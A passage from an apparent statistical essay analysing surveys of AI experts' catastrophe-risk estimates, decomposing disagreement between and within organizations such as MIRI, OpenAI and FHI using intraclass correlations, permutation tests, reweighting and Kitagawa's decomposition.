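LEAP is useful here because it combines repeated questions, careful definitions and a comparison of groups. It sought experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult. It listed highly cited computer scientists and researchers with top-rated conference papers, leading economists, people in the AI industry, and research staff at policy institutions. Invited experts could recommend others, which added 172 names. Of the 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys, 76 were computer scientists, 68 were economists, 76 were industry employees and 119 were policy experts. LEAP assigned people to groups by their current employment, so a well-known academic who had moved to an AI lab counted as industry.

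Fifty-seven of the 1,640 people on the industry list took part, compared with 96 of the 881 on the policy list. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources to where they do the most good, made up 14% of invitees and 28% of respondents. LEAP counted everyone whose work focuses on AI safety as having such ties, so it probably overrepresents safety researchers too. When Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to match the invitees more closely, the overall forecasts barely changed.

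For many questions, panelists gave a range as well as a best guess. For example, each expert gave a 25th percentile, a median and a 75th percentile for the share of US working hours in which people will use generative AI. Murphy and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to each person's three numbers, pooled the distributions, and applied the law of total variance with individual forecasters in place of organizations. The within part is the average width of people's own distributions, and the between part is how far apart the distributions' centers are. Across all these questions, 49% of the variation came from forecasters' own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between them. For working hours in 2030, the figures were 53% and 47%. These percentages depend somewhat on the assumed shape of the distributions, especially at the extremes.

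In LEAP, "within" refers to each person's own uncertainty. Disagreement among colleagues is part of the 51% that comes from differences between people, so comparing organizations would require splitting that 51% into differences between organizations and differences within them.

The 51% also doesn't apply to risk beliefs, because a catastrophe either happens or doesn't. A person who gives such an event a probability $p$ has an uncertainty of $p(1-p)$. In the eight-person field with beliefs of 10%, 30%, 50% and 70%, this averages 0.19. The variance of the beliefs is 0.05 on a 0-to-1 scale. Disagreement between people therefore accounts for 0.05 of the total 0.24, or about 21%.

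Murphy and colleagues next compared the four professions in pairs on 68 forecasts about AI progress, which gave 408 comparisons. Only 32 of these, or 7.8%, were statistically significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about 20. The excess is hard to interpret because the same people answered every question, so the comparisons are not independent. The groups were also small. Between two groups of 76, a real gap of less than about half a standard deviation would often not be statistically significant. But such a gap would account for only about 5% of the variance, so profession probably explains little of the disagreement on these questions.

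Employers could still matter a great deal. The policy group includes staff from both the AI Now Institute, which concentrates on the power of technology companies, and the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause in AI development. If their forecasts differed widely, they could offset each other in the group's average. In the industry group, 20 people worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, an average of four per company. LEAP had no separate category for safety researchers, so its result is compatible with the large differences Field found between safety researchers and other experts.

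The first three surveys mainly covered capabilities, adoption and investment. The ninth, from May and June 2026, covered catastrophe, defined as the deaths of over a tenth of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's probability of an AI-related catastrophe under two assumptions about progress by 2030.

| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
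|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The definition leaves less room for interpretation than "disempowerment", but it excludes a permanent loss of human control in which few people die. Someone who sees that outcome as the main danger could give a low answer and still be very worried. The survey also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. The institute's summary doesn't divide the experts by profession or employer.

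Asking about risk separately for slow and rapid AI progress would help when comparing organizations. Suppose progress will be either slow or rapid, and staff at two institutes all agree that the risk by 2100 is 2% if it is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If one institute considers rapid progress 20% likely and the other considers it 80% likely, their overall risk estimates are 3.6% and 8.4%. A single question about overall risk would show this gap, but only the separate questions would show that the institutes agree about the danger at each speed and differ only in how likely they think rapid progress is.

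### Raw probabilities or log-odds

A researcher has to decide what counts as a large disagreement before calculating any variances. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a group of concerned experts put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and a group of skeptics put it at 0.12%. The difference is about 20 percentage points, which is smaller than the difference between 50% and 75%. But the concerned group's estimate is more than 160 times the skeptics'. Log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, give much more weight to differences near 0% and 100% than raw probabilities do.

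| Two answers | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12% and 20% | 20 | 5.3 |
| 1% and 10% | 9 | 2.4 |
| 41% and 50% | 9 | 0.4 |
| 50% and 75% | 25 | 1.1 |
| 90% and 99% | 9 | 2.4 |

Raw probabilities suit questions about expected harm. If a policy would prevent the catastrophe, a 9-point rise in the catastrophe's probability adds the same amount to the policy's value whether the probability starts at 1% or 41%. Log-odds suit questions about evidence. Moving from 1% to 10% takes evidence that is 11 times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, while moving from 41% to 50% takes evidence that is only about 1.4 times as likely.

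Comparing answers as raw probabilities or as log-odds can change which organizations seem to agree. Suppose everyone at one institute answers 0.1%, everyone at a second answers 10%, and everyone at a third answers 40%. In raw probabilities, the second institute is closer to the first (about 10 percentage points apart) than to the third (30 points). In log-odds, it is closer to the third (1.8 apart) than to the first (4.7).

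The researcher also has to estimate noise on the scale used for the analysis. An answer that varies between 1% and 5% adds almost no noise in raw probabilities but moves by 1.7 in log-odds. An answer that varies between 40% and 60% moves by 20 percentage points but by only 0.8 in log-odds.

Answers of exactly 0% or 100% have no finite log-odds, so researchers usually replace them with values such as 0.1% and 99.9%. A zero becomes −6.9 if it is replaced with 0.1% and −9.2 if it is replaced with 0.01%. In an organization of ten people, that difference in one answer changes the average log-odds by 0.23. Dropping the zeros would be worse, because it would remove the least worried people from the data.

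## Calculating the between-organization share from survey answers

Separating a field's disagreement into between-organization and within-organization parts requires each respondent's probability estimate and employer. Recent surveys rarely publish both. Field gives averages for three kinds of job, Murphy and colleagues compare professions, and the organizers of the 2026 Summit omitted affiliations. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, published both in 2021. His data are too old to describe current opinion, but anyone can use them to repeat the calculation and see how easily the result changes.

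### Bensinger's May 2021 survey

Bensinger wrote directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. He also asked representatives of five organizations to forward the survey to everyone there who worked on long-term AI topics or had done a lot of such work in the past. The organizations were OpenAI, DeepMind, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Open Philanthropy and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford University research group that closed in 2024. About 117 people received the survey, and 44 of them (roughly 38%) answered. The 117 is approximate because OpenAI's representative posted the survey in an 85-person chat channel and guessed how many members qualified.

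The survey's two main questions both asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been. In question 1 the cause was too little technical safety research, and in question 2 it was AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. Question 2 is closer to a general risk belief, because question 1 leaves out catastrophes that even a huge research effort wouldn't prevent. Respondents also disagreed about what such an effort would include. Both questions included outcomes other than extinction and set no time limit.

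Respondents could also state their affiliation, and 27 did, but none named DeepMind. Of the 17 who left the field blank, one answered question 2 with a range from 10% to 90%, which leaves 16 usable answers with no stated affiliation.

### From 27 answers to a share of 61%

People typed their answers as decimals or percentages, so the first step is to convert them all to one scale. The table lists the answers to question 2 in percent, while the sums of squares use probabilities from 0 to 1.

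| Organization | Answers (%) | Average | Between sum of squares | Within sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 66, 70, 70, 96, 98 | 80% | 0.905 | 0.098 |
| CHAI or UC Berkeley | 15, 63 | 39% | 0.000 | 0.115 |
| Open Philanthropy | 6, 35, 50, 50 | 35% | 0.002 | 0.129 |
| FHI | 10, 10, 10, 12, 15, 15, 40, 50, 50, 56 | 27% | 0.113 | 0.345 |
| OpenAI | 2, 10, 22, 30, 30, 30 | 21% | 0.169 | 0.073 |
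| All 27 people | | 37% | 1.190 | 0.759 |

A sum of squares is a variance before it is divided by the number of people. For the between column, for example, MIRI's average of 0.80 is 0.426 above the overall average of 0.374. The square of 0.426 is 0.181, and multiplying by MIRI's five people gives 0.905. For the within column, the five people's distances from their own average are −0.14, −0.10, −0.10, +0.16 and +0.18, and their squares add up to 0.098.

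Adding up each column gives 1.190 between organizations and 0.759 within them, or 1.949 in total. (The column totals use unrounded values.) The raw between-organization share is therefore

$$\frac{1.190}{1.190 + 0.759} = 0.61$$

Dividing the sums by 27 gives variances of 441 squared percentage points between organizations and 281 within them, for a total of 722. The standard deviation of all 27 answers is about 27 percentage points.

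MIRI alone contributes 76% of the between-organization variation (0.905 of 1.190), and the averages of the other four organizations lie within 19 points of each other. A share of 61% therefore doesn't mean that the five organizations have five distinct outlooks.

### The intraclass correlation

Small groups have different averages even when affiliation has nothing to do with belief. Randomly assigning the 27 answers to five groups of these sizes would produce a between-group share of 4/26, or 15%, on average. The 4 is the number of groups minus one, and the 26 is the number of people minus one. A raw share of 15% would therefore be no evidence that organizations differ.

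The intraclass correlation adjusts for this. *Analysing cluster randomised controlled trials using GLMM, GEE1, GEE2, and QIF*, a paper on trials that assign whole groups to treatments, describes it as the correlation between any two members of the same group. To estimate it, a researcher divides the between sum of squares by the number of organizations minus one, and the within sum by the number of people minus the number of organizations:

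$$MSB = \frac{1.190}{5-1} = 0.2975 \qquad MSW = \frac{0.759}{27-5} = 0.0345$$

These are the mean squares. $MSW$ estimates the variance among colleagues, $W$. $MSB$ contains that same variance, because a group's average moves with the luck of who is in it, plus the true variance between organizations, $B$, multiplied by the typical group size. Subtracting one from the other and dividing by the group size isolates the true variance:

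$$B = \frac{MSB - MSW}{n_0} = \frac{0.2975 - 0.0345}{5.07} = 0.0518$$

$$\text{intraclass correlation} = \frac{B}{B + W} = \frac{0.0518}{0.0518 + 0.0345} = 0.60$$

The group size $n_0$ is slightly below the plain average of 5.4 because the organizations have unequal numbers of respondents. With $N$ people, $g$ organizations and $n_j$ people in organization $j$, the formula is

$$n_0 = \frac{1}{g-1}\left(N - \frac{\sum_j n_j^2}{N}\right) = \frac{1}{4}\left(27 - \frac{181}{27}\right) = 5.07$$

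Using the plain average instead, as the trial paper does, gives 0.59.

The correction for chance lowers the share only from 0.61 to 0.60 because the intraclass correlation also makes a second change, which raises the share. It treats the five organizations as a sample from a larger population of organizations, whose averages probably vary more than those of the five. A researcher interested only in these five can correct for chance alone by subtracting four times $MSW$, or 0.138, from the between sum of squares. This leaves 1.052 out of 1.949, or 54%.

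### How uncertain the estimate is

A standard error shows how much an estimate would typically vary if the researcher repeated the survey with new organizations and new people. *Review of sample size determination methods for the intraclass correlation coefficient* gives a formula by Swiger and colleagues for the squared standard error. Writing $\rho$ for the intraclass correlation, it is

$$SE^2 = \frac{2(N-1)(1-\rho)^2\,[1+(n_0-1)\rho]^2}{n_0^2\,(N-g)(g-1)}$$

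With 27 people, five organizations and $\rho = 0.60$, the squared standard error is 98.6/2266, or 0.044, and the standard error is 0.21. Two other formulas in the review give 0.19 and 0.24. All three formulas are approximations for large samples, and five organizations is a very small sample.

The usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side, would run from 0.19 to 1.01, although an intraclass correlation can't exceed 1. *Meta-analytic pooling of intraclass correlation coefficient estimates* describes a transformation by the statistician Ronald Fisher that avoids this. The researcher first calculates

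$$Z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+(n_0-1)\rho}{1-\rho}$$

which is 1.08 here. The squared standard error of $Z$ is half of $1/(g-1) + 1/(N-g)$, so its standard error is 0.38 and its 95% interval runs from 0.32 to 1.83. Converted back, the interval for the intraclass correlation is 0.15 to 0.88. The true value could be modest or very high.

Surveying more organizations would narrow this interval much faster than surveying more people at the same five. Suppose the true value is 0.6 and a researcher can survey 150 people. Swiger's formula gives a standard error of about 0.18 for five organizations with 30 respondents each, only slightly smaller than the one for Bensinger's 27 respondents. For thirty organizations with five respondents each, it gives 0.08. With only five organizations, most of the uncertainty comes from which five they are, and surveying more of their staff can't reduce that part.

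### The permutation test

A permutation test reassigns affiliations at random, leaving every answer unchanged, to measure how often chance alone would produce a between-organization share as large as the one observed. In the eight-person field, the share is 0.80 after both trades. There are 70 ways to divide eight people into two offices of four. Only two of them, the actual division and its mirror image, give a share of 0.80 or more, so the probability of such a share by chance is 2/70, or about 3%. After only one trade, the share is 0.45. Ten of the 70 divisions give a share at least that large, a probability of 14%, so a share of 0.45 among eight people is weak evidence that the offices differ.

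Bensinger's 27 answers have far too many possible divisions to list, so a computer would draw some at random:

1. Keep the 27 answers and the group sizes of 5, 2, 4, 10 and 6.
2. Deal the answers to the groups at random and calculate the raw share.
3. Repeat this 100,000 times and count how often the share reaches 61%.

The p-value is the proportion of shuffles that reach 61%. The F test, an older method that compares $MSB$ with $MSW$ and assumes that answers follow a bell curve, gives a p-value of about 2 in 10,000. The permutation test doesn't need that assumption, but its p-value should be similarly small.

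The five highest of the 27 answers all came from MIRI. If the answers were assigned to organizations at random, MIRI would get those five in only one of 80,730 cases. Calculating such a probability after noticing a pattern exaggerates the evidence, but at least one reader had predicted this pattern before Bensinger released the answers, guessing that answers to question 1 would average 40% at MIRI and 7% elsewhere. The actual averages were 70% and 19%.

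A small p-value is evidence against the idea that affiliation and belief are unrelated, but it doesn't show that all five organizations differ, or why any of them do. The test also assumes that the 27 people answered independently. If three colleagues had discussed the survey and settled on similar numbers, the test would still count their answers as three independent pieces of evidence.

### Leaving out one organization at a time

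Because MIRI accounted for most of the between-organization sum of squares, the next check is to repeat the calculation without MIRI, and then without each of the other organizations in turn.

| Organization left out | Raw share | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 0.60 |
| MIRI | 11% | 0 |
| CHAI or UC Berkeley | 65% | 0.67 |
| Open Philanthropy | 65% | 0.67 |
| FHI | 71% | 0.70 |
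| OpenAI | 59% | 0.60 |

Without MIRI, the remaining 22 people have a raw share of 11%, which is less than the 14% that assigning them to organizations at random would produce on average. The intraclass correlation is −0.06. Researchers usually report a negative result as zero, because the variance between organizations can't be negative. The four organizations' averages are no further apart than chance would put them, but this doesn't prove that the organizations had the same outlook, because 22 people are too few to detect a moderate difference.

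Leaving out any organization other than MIRI barely changes the share. The survey therefore supports the conclusion that in May 2021 the MIRI researchers who named their employer were much more worried than the other respondents who named theirs, but not the broader conclusion that organizations differ. Dividing the 27 people into just two groups, MIRI and everyone else, already gives a share of 57%. The main result still includes MIRI because its researchers were part of the field, and removing the most worried organization because it is the most worried would bias any estimate.

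The between-organization share also depends on the proportion of respondents who came from MIRI. MIRI staff were 5 of the 27 people who named an employer (19%), but 17 of the roughly 117 people invited (15%). Weighting MIRI at 15% instead lowers the share from 61% to 56%. In another survey from the same period, which went to a broader set of organizations, only one of the 43 people who named an employer worked at MIRI. If MIRI had supplied one person in 43 in Bensinger's data, and each organization's average and internal spread had stayed the same, the share would have been about 25%.

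Field's 2025 survey shows the same effect among professions. The groups' averages, their sizes and the overall standard deviation are enough for a rough calculation without the individual answers. On whether people overstate catastrophic risks, the variance between his three groups is about 0.27. Field gives an overall standard deviation of 1.19, or a variance of 1.42, so about 19% of the variance lay between professions. (This ignores the few respondents who chose "other".) The safety researchers answered very differently from everyone else, but they were too few to account for much of the total variance. On whether safety work wastes time, the groups gave similar answers, and the between-profession share is about 2%.

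Bensinger's own forecast was also higher than the survey result. In 2017, after talking with a researcher outside MIRI, he had estimated that at least 80% of safety researchers at MIRI, FHI, CHAI, OpenAI and DeepMind would give more than 10% to a claim much like question 1. In the survey, 11 of the 19 technical and strategy researchers who named one of these organizations (58%) gave question 1 more than 10%. He thought opinions had partly shifted since 2017, but he also doubted his original estimate. Someone at MIRI could easily have guessed too high, because all five MIRI respondents gave at least 26% on question 1, while the median elsewhere was 10%.

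### Changing the question, the scale or the respondents

Question 1 gives a raw share of 58%, so the choice between the two questions makes little difference to the overall result. The choice matters slightly more when MIRI is excluded. Question 1 then gives a share of 19% and an intraclass correlation of 0.07.

Some respondents said how their answer would change under another reading of question 2. One MIRI researcher would have lowered 96% to about 85% if the question excluded outcomes that careless developers hadn't strictly tried to avoid. One person at FHI offered 15% instead of 50%, and another offered 38% instead of 56%. Substituting these three numbers raises the share from 61% to 67%, mainly because the two FHI answers move closer to those of their colleagues. Only the answers of people who wrote a comment could be adjusted, so 67% is no better an estimate than 61%. But the difference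 shows that the question's wording could shift the share by several percentage points even if everyone's view of the future stayed the same.

On log-odds, which stretch differences near 0% and 100%, the share falls to 55% and the intraclass correlation to 0.53. MIRI's average is still far from the others, but its staff's answers are more spread out. Answers of 66% and 98%, for example, are 32 percentage points apart, but their odds are about 2 to 1 and 49 to 1. MIRI's five people account for 27% of the within-organization variation on log-odds, compared with 13% on the probability scale. The single answer of 2% at OpenAI accounts for 15%, compared with 5% on the probability scale. Leaving out MIRI lowers the between-organization share on log-odds to 9%, so the dependence on one organization doesn't come from the choice of scale.

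Differences between organizations could also reflect the kind of work people do. All five MIRI respondents said they did technical safety research, while none of the four at Open Philanthropy did. If technical researchers everywhere were more worried than strategy researchers, MIRI would look unusual just because of its staff's specialty. But among the 15 technical researchers who named an employer, the between-organization share is 71%. The split between technical and strategy work therefore doesn't explain the difference between MIRI and the others, although 15 people at four organizations are too few to give a precise figure.

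### People who did not name an employer

The 16 people who gave a usable answer but no employer were somewhat more worried than the other 27, with an average of 45% compared with 37%. They also disagreed more with one another, with a standard deviation of 32 points. Six of them gave 60% or higher, the same number as among the other 27. Leaving out these 16 people removes more than a third of the usable answers, including some of the most extreme ones.

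Treating them as a sixth organization lowers the raw share to 35% and the intraclass correlation to 0.31, while treating each as a separate organization raises the raw share to 79%. Both results are artifacts of the grouping, and the same would be true for independent researchers.

A better way to see how much the blanks matter is to assign the 16 people to the five named organizations under extreme assumptions. If each person worked at the organization whose average was closest to their own answer, the six most worried would be at MIRI, most of the least worried would be at OpenAI, and the share would be 75%. If instead the six most worried worked at OpenAI and the other ten at MIRI, MIRI's average would fall to 42%, OpenAI's would rise to 51%, and the share would be only 9%.

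The second assignment is hard to believe because it requires that all of MIRI's most worried staff named their employer while the less worried ones did not. A milder version is still consistent with the answers. Some of the 16 may also have worked at DeepMind or recently left OpenAI, in which case neither assignment is right. The 61% applies to the 27 people who named an employer, and extending it to all 44 respondents requires an assumption about the rest.

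Survey links that record each respondent's employer would avoid much of this problem. Without them, the survey can offer a less revealing answer, such as "a nonprofit", to people who don't want to name their organization. The researcher could then still include these people when comparing sectors.

### Sectors, organizations, teams and people

Organizations belong to sectors, such as AI companies, nonprofits and universities, and contain teams. The law of total variance works at each of these levels in turn:

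total variance = between sectors + between organizations in the same sector + between teams in the same organization + between people on the same team

To split the variation in survey answers by level, a researcher measures the distance from each sector's average to the field's, from each organization's average to its sector's, from each team's average to its organization's, and from each person's answer to their team's average. The researcher then squares these distances and adds them up at each level, counting a group's squared distance once for each person in it. The four sums add up to the total sum of squares.

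OpenAI is the only company in Bensinger's data. MIRI and Open Philanthropy are the nonprofits, and FHI and CHAI are the university groups. The sector averages are 21% for the company, 60% for the nonprofits and 29% for the university groups. Bensinger didn't ask about teams, but respondents said whether they did technical research, strategy research or neither, and these roles can stand in for teams. One MIRI respondent ticked both kinds of research and counts as technical here.

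| Level | Sum of squares | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Between sectors | 0.720 | 37% |
| Between organizations in the same sector | 0.470 | 24% |
| Between roles in the same organization | 0.033 | 2% |
| Between people in the same role and organization | 0.726 | 37% |

The first two rows add up to the 61% between-organization share found earlier. Grouping respondents by sector instead of organization lowers that share by 24 percentage points, nearly all of it because MIRI (80%) and Open Philanthropy (35%) are both far from the nonprofit average of 60%. Roles add only 2%, less than the roughly 7% expected from dividing colleagues at random into groups of the same sizes.

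The 37% share for sectors is weak evidence that sectors differ. OpenAI is the only company in the data, so any difference between it and the other organizations could be due to OpenAI or to companies in general, and no calculation can separate the two. A permutation test for sectors also has to shuffle whole organizations, because colleagues all belong to the same sector. There are only 15 ways to divide five organizations into two pairs and a single. Across these groupings, the sector share ranges from 10% to 60%. Eight of the 15, including the real one, give a share of at least 37%, so a random grouping would do as well as the real one about half the time.

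The sector share also depends on how sectors are defined. Open Philanthropy mainly gave out grants, whereas MIRI did research, so a researcher could reasonably put funders in their own sector. This change alone raises the sector share from 37% to 60%, because MIRI then has a sector to itself. A survey needs several organizations in every sector to estimate a sector's contribution separately from that of its organizations, and the same applies to teams within organizations.

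## How the weight given to labs, nonprofits and academics moves the average

To get a field-wide average, an analyst multiplies each group's average by that group's weight and adds up the results. If group $j$ has an average belief of $m_j$ and a weight of $w_j$, and the weights add up to 1, then

$$m = \sum_j w_j\,m_j$$

On question 2 of Bensinger's 2021 survey, respondents who named an employer averaged 80% at MIRI, 39% at CHAI, 35% at Open Philanthropy, 27% at FHI and 21% at OpenAI. The overall average can be anywhere between 21% and 80%, depending on the weight given to each organization.

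Shifting weight from one group to another changes the overall average by the weight shifted times the difference between the two groups' averages. Shifting 10 percentage points of weight from OpenAI to MIRI raises the overall average by 5.9 points, but shifting the same weight from OpenAI to FHI raises it by only 0.6.

The between-organization variance therefore limits how far any reweighting can move the average. To find the limit, divide each organization's new weight by its old one and take the standard deviation (SD) of these ratios, counting each organization by its old weight. Then

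$$|\text{new average} - \text{old average}| \le \text{SD of the ratios} \times \text{between-organization SD}$$

In Bensinger's data, the between-organization SD is 21 points. When MIRI is left out, the ratios of new to old weights have an SD of 0.48, so the average can move by at most 0.48 × 21, or about 10 points. It moves by 9.7. Giving every organization the same weight raises the limit to 12 points but moves the average by only 3, because CHAI, which gains the most weight, is close to the overall average. Disagreement within organizations doesn't enter the formula. Reweighting barely changed LEAP's forecasts, probably because its four professions mostly gave similar answers.

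### Six weightings of the same 27 answers

The table applies six sets of weights to the 27 answers. The sector rows use the same three sectors as the earlier split by level, with OpenAI as the only lab, and give everyone in a sector equal weight.

| Weights | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Every respondent counts equally | 37% | 30% |
| Every organization counts equally | 40% | 35% |
| MIRI counts for 1 person in 43 | 29% | 30% |
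| MIRI left out | 28% | 26% |
| Labs 70%, nonprofits 20%, university groups 10% | 29% | 30% |
| Labs 20%, nonprofits 60%, university groups 20% | 46% | 50% |

Counting organizations equally raises the mean mostly because it cuts the weight of FHI, which has a low average, from 10 of 27 people to one of five organizations. In the last row, MIRI's five people get a third of the total weight, compared with a ninth in the row above.

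The median, the answer that splits the total weight in half, falls by only 4 points when MIRI is left out, while the mean falls by nearly 10. MIRI's five answers are the highest of the 27, so removing them moves the midpoint from the 14th-lowest answer (30%) to halfway between the 11th and 12th (22% and 30%). The median doesn't depend on how far above it those five answers are. If all five had been 66%, the mean would have been 35% instead of 37%, and the median would still have been 30%.

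The median isn't always steadier than the mean, though. Under the 20/60/20 weights, the median rises by 20 points and the mean by 9. Only two of the 27 answers lie between 30% and 50%, and four people answered exactly 50%, so a median that moves above 30% soon reaches 50%. Reporting only the median therefore doesn't remove the effect of the weights.

### A survey with fewer MIRI staff

The weight of 1 in 43 comes from another survey of much the same field, described in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021). In August 2020, nine months before Bensinger's survey, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett invited 135 people who worked on AI safety and governance, and 75 of them (56%) answered. The people invited were staff at twelve organizations and some independent researchers. Four of the organizations (MIRI, CHAI, FHI and Open Philanthropy) were also on Bensinger's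 list. The others included Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, but not OpenAI or DeepMind.

Most of the questions concerned how a catastrophe would happen. Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divided the probability among five scenarios and a catch-all category. In the first, a single AI system quickly takes over the world. In the second, many systems accidentally trained to seek influence take over. In the third, systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the ones people care about. The last two are a war made worse by AI and deliberate misuse.

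The median answers for the five scenarios were between 10% and 12.5%, and the catch-all got 20%. Individual answers varied far more than these medians. For every scenario, at least one person gave 70% or higher, while 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. Respondents rated their confidence in their answers from 0 ("completely uncertain") to 6, and the median rating was 2.

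The respondents also estimated the overall probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI, with a mean of 23% and a median of 10%. For the next 50 years, the mean was 12% and the median 5%. Clarke and his colleagues had promised that only the three of them would see the raw answers, and they published no averages by organization. They disclosed that one of the 43 people who named an affiliation worked at MIRI. In Bensinger's survey, five of the 27 who named an affiliation worked there.

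The mean of all 43 usable answers to Bensinger's question 2 is 40%, 17 points above the 23% from Clarke's survey. This gap is surprising because Clarke's question also included wars and misuse. Bensinger's *Predict responses to the “existential risk from AI” survey* (2021), which published the method before the results, shows that question 2 covered only AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. Clarke's median respondent gave the three scenarios without war or misuse a combined 50%. If about half of the 23% is therefore comparable to question 2, the real gap is closer to 30 points. This estimate is rough because it multiplies a mean by a median, and some of the catch-all category may belong with the three scenarios.

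### Splitting the gap between the two surveys

In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for splitting a difference between two averages into a part that comes from the mix of groups and a part that comes from differences inside the groups. Demographers use it, for example, to compare death rates in a young country and an old one. For surveys 1 and 2,

$$m_1 - m_2 = \sum_j (w_{1j}-w_{2j})\,\frac{m_{1j}+m_{2j}}{2} \;+\; \sum_j (m_{1j}-m_{2j})\,\frac{w_{1j}+w_{2j}}{2}$$

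The first sum is the composition effect. It multiplies each group's change in weight by the group's average belief across the two surveys, so it would be zero if both surveys had drawn the same share of people from each group. The second sum is the remainder, which multiplies each group's change in belief by its average weight.

The full formula needs group averages from both surveys. Since Clarke and his colleagues published none, an outsider can only calculate the composition effect with Bensinger's averages, using two groups, MIRI and everyone else:

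| Step | Mean | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| All 43 usable answers to Bensinger's question 2 | 40% | |
| Only the 27 people who named an employer | 37% | 3 |
| The same 27, with MIRI weighted at 1 in 43 | 29% | 8 |
| Clarke, Carlier and Schuett | 23% | 6 |

MIRI's larger share of Bensinger's respondents accounts for about 8 of the 17 points, and the people who left their employer blank account for another 3. This calculation assumes that the 32 people in Clarke's survey who did not state an affiliation had the same mix of employers as the 43 who did.

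Kitagawa's full formula would give a similar composition effect, 9 points, if Clarke's one identified MIRI respondent had answered 80%. If that person had answered 40%, the effect would be less than 6 points. The result depends heavily on that answer because the formula takes half of its estimate of the gap between MIRI and everyone else from Clarke's survey. Using Bensinger's averages alone is cruder but relies on five MIRI respondents.

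The 6-point remainder is also uncertain. The average of Bensinger's 22 respondents outside MIRI has a standard error of 4 points, so chance alone could produce much of the remainder. But dividing respondents only into MIRI and non-MIRI ignores other differences between the two samples. OpenAI had the lowest average in Bensinger's survey, and Clarke and his colleagues didn't invite its staff. Leaving out OpenAI raises the reweighted mean from 29% to 32% and the remainder from 6 to 9 points.

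The people who ran the two surveys publicly discussed the gap after Bensinger posted his results but before Clarke's team posted theirs. Clarke's team suggested that chance, the difference in MIRI's share, and the wording might explain it. Some of their respondents may have read "existential catastrophe" as "extinction" despite the definition, and Bensinger's phrase about a future "drastically less" valuable than it could have been may sound more likely. The team also repeated two of Bensinger's own suggestions. His survey grew out of a forum argument in which he had defended high estimates, so his numbers may have anchored respondents who followed it. Others may have wanted to please Bensinger, a MIRI employee.

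Bensinger added that the answer format in Clarke's survey could make low answers seem normal. Bensinger's respondents typed a number, while Clarke's chose from a list that started at 0.0001% and had fourteen options below 10% but only two above 90%. Clarke's team had used a list because people reason badly about very small probabilities when they have to type them. Bensinger also noted that his survey was much shorter, which may have attracted busier people or people less interested in the topic, and that Clarke's team had looked for researchers who had taken time to form their own views about the risk.

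He had expected MIRI's presence to matter less than the differences between the two surveys' other respondents. The split suggests that it mattered at least as much as everything else in the remainder combined, unless one counts the extra outcomes in Clarke's question. None of the other explanations has a numerical estimate. A survey could estimate the effect of the answer format by giving a random half of its respondents a list of answers and letting the other half type their own.

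### Which weights answer which question

An estimate of the average AI safety researcher's belief should weight each organization by the number of researchers who work there. Weighting by the number of respondents is equivalent only if the response rate is the same at every organization. Using the number of people Bensinger invited from each organization as its headcount gives MIRI a weight of 15% and lowers the mean from 37% to 35%.

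An average that weights organizations equally instead measures what a typical organization's staff believe. A government that invites one representative from each institute to a hearing will hear roughly this average, if the representatives resemble their colleagues. With equal weights, a group of two people counts as much as a group of two hundred, and a large organization that splits in half doubles its weight.

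Equal organizational weights also have a statistical argument behind them. If colleagues have read the same essays and argued with each other for years, asking a tenth colleague adds little to what the first nine said. Suppose an analyst treats the organizations as a sample from a larger population and wants the most precise estimate of that population's average. The best weight for an organization with $n$ respondents is proportional to

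$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the intraclass correlation. At Bensinger's estimate of 0.60, five respondents get a weight of 1.5 and ten get 1.6, so organizations count almost equally. At a correlation of 0, which is the estimate without MIRI, ten respondents count twice as much as five. The best weights therefore depend on a number that the data barely pin down.

Sector weights make sense when somebody has decided how much say each sector should have, for example on an advisory board with equal numbers of seats for labs, nonprofits and universities. Weighting the three sectors equally gives an average of 37% on the 2021 data, which is by coincidence the same as weighting respondents equally.

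Weights based on seniority or influence suit a reader who wants to predict what organizations will do, because a lab's leaders have more say than its interns. These weights are hard to measure, and even a simple count of safety papers depends on who gets credit. In one 2026 tally, MATS, a program that pairs new researchers with mentors, leads with 48 papers when each paper is credited to one main institution, and Google DeepMind has 42. When every author's affiliation counts, Google DeepMind appears on 107. Influence also depends partly on the opinions being studied, because people who share a popular view may get more citations and invitations.

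Restricting a survey to one kind of work also weights the average, by giving everyone else a weight of zero. Among the 15 technical researchers who named an employer in 2021, the mean is 46%, which is 9 points higher than the mean for all 27 people, because five of the 15 worked at MIRI.

### How many people work where

Weighting by headcount requires a count of the field, and there is no official one. In September 2025 Stephen McAleese estimated that the field had the equivalent of about 600 full-time people doing technical AI safety work and about 500 doing non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. In 2022 he had estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical. He searched for organizations, visited their websites and guessed how many of their staff worked on safety.

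| Organization | Technical | Non-technical |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 50 | 25 |
| Anthropic | 40 | not listed |
| METR | 31 | not listed |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | 10 |
| Apollo Research | 19 | not listed |
| OpenAI | 15 | 10 |
| CHAI | 10 | not listed |
| MIRI | closed in 2024 | 5 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | not listed | 40 |
| European AI Office | not listed | 50 |

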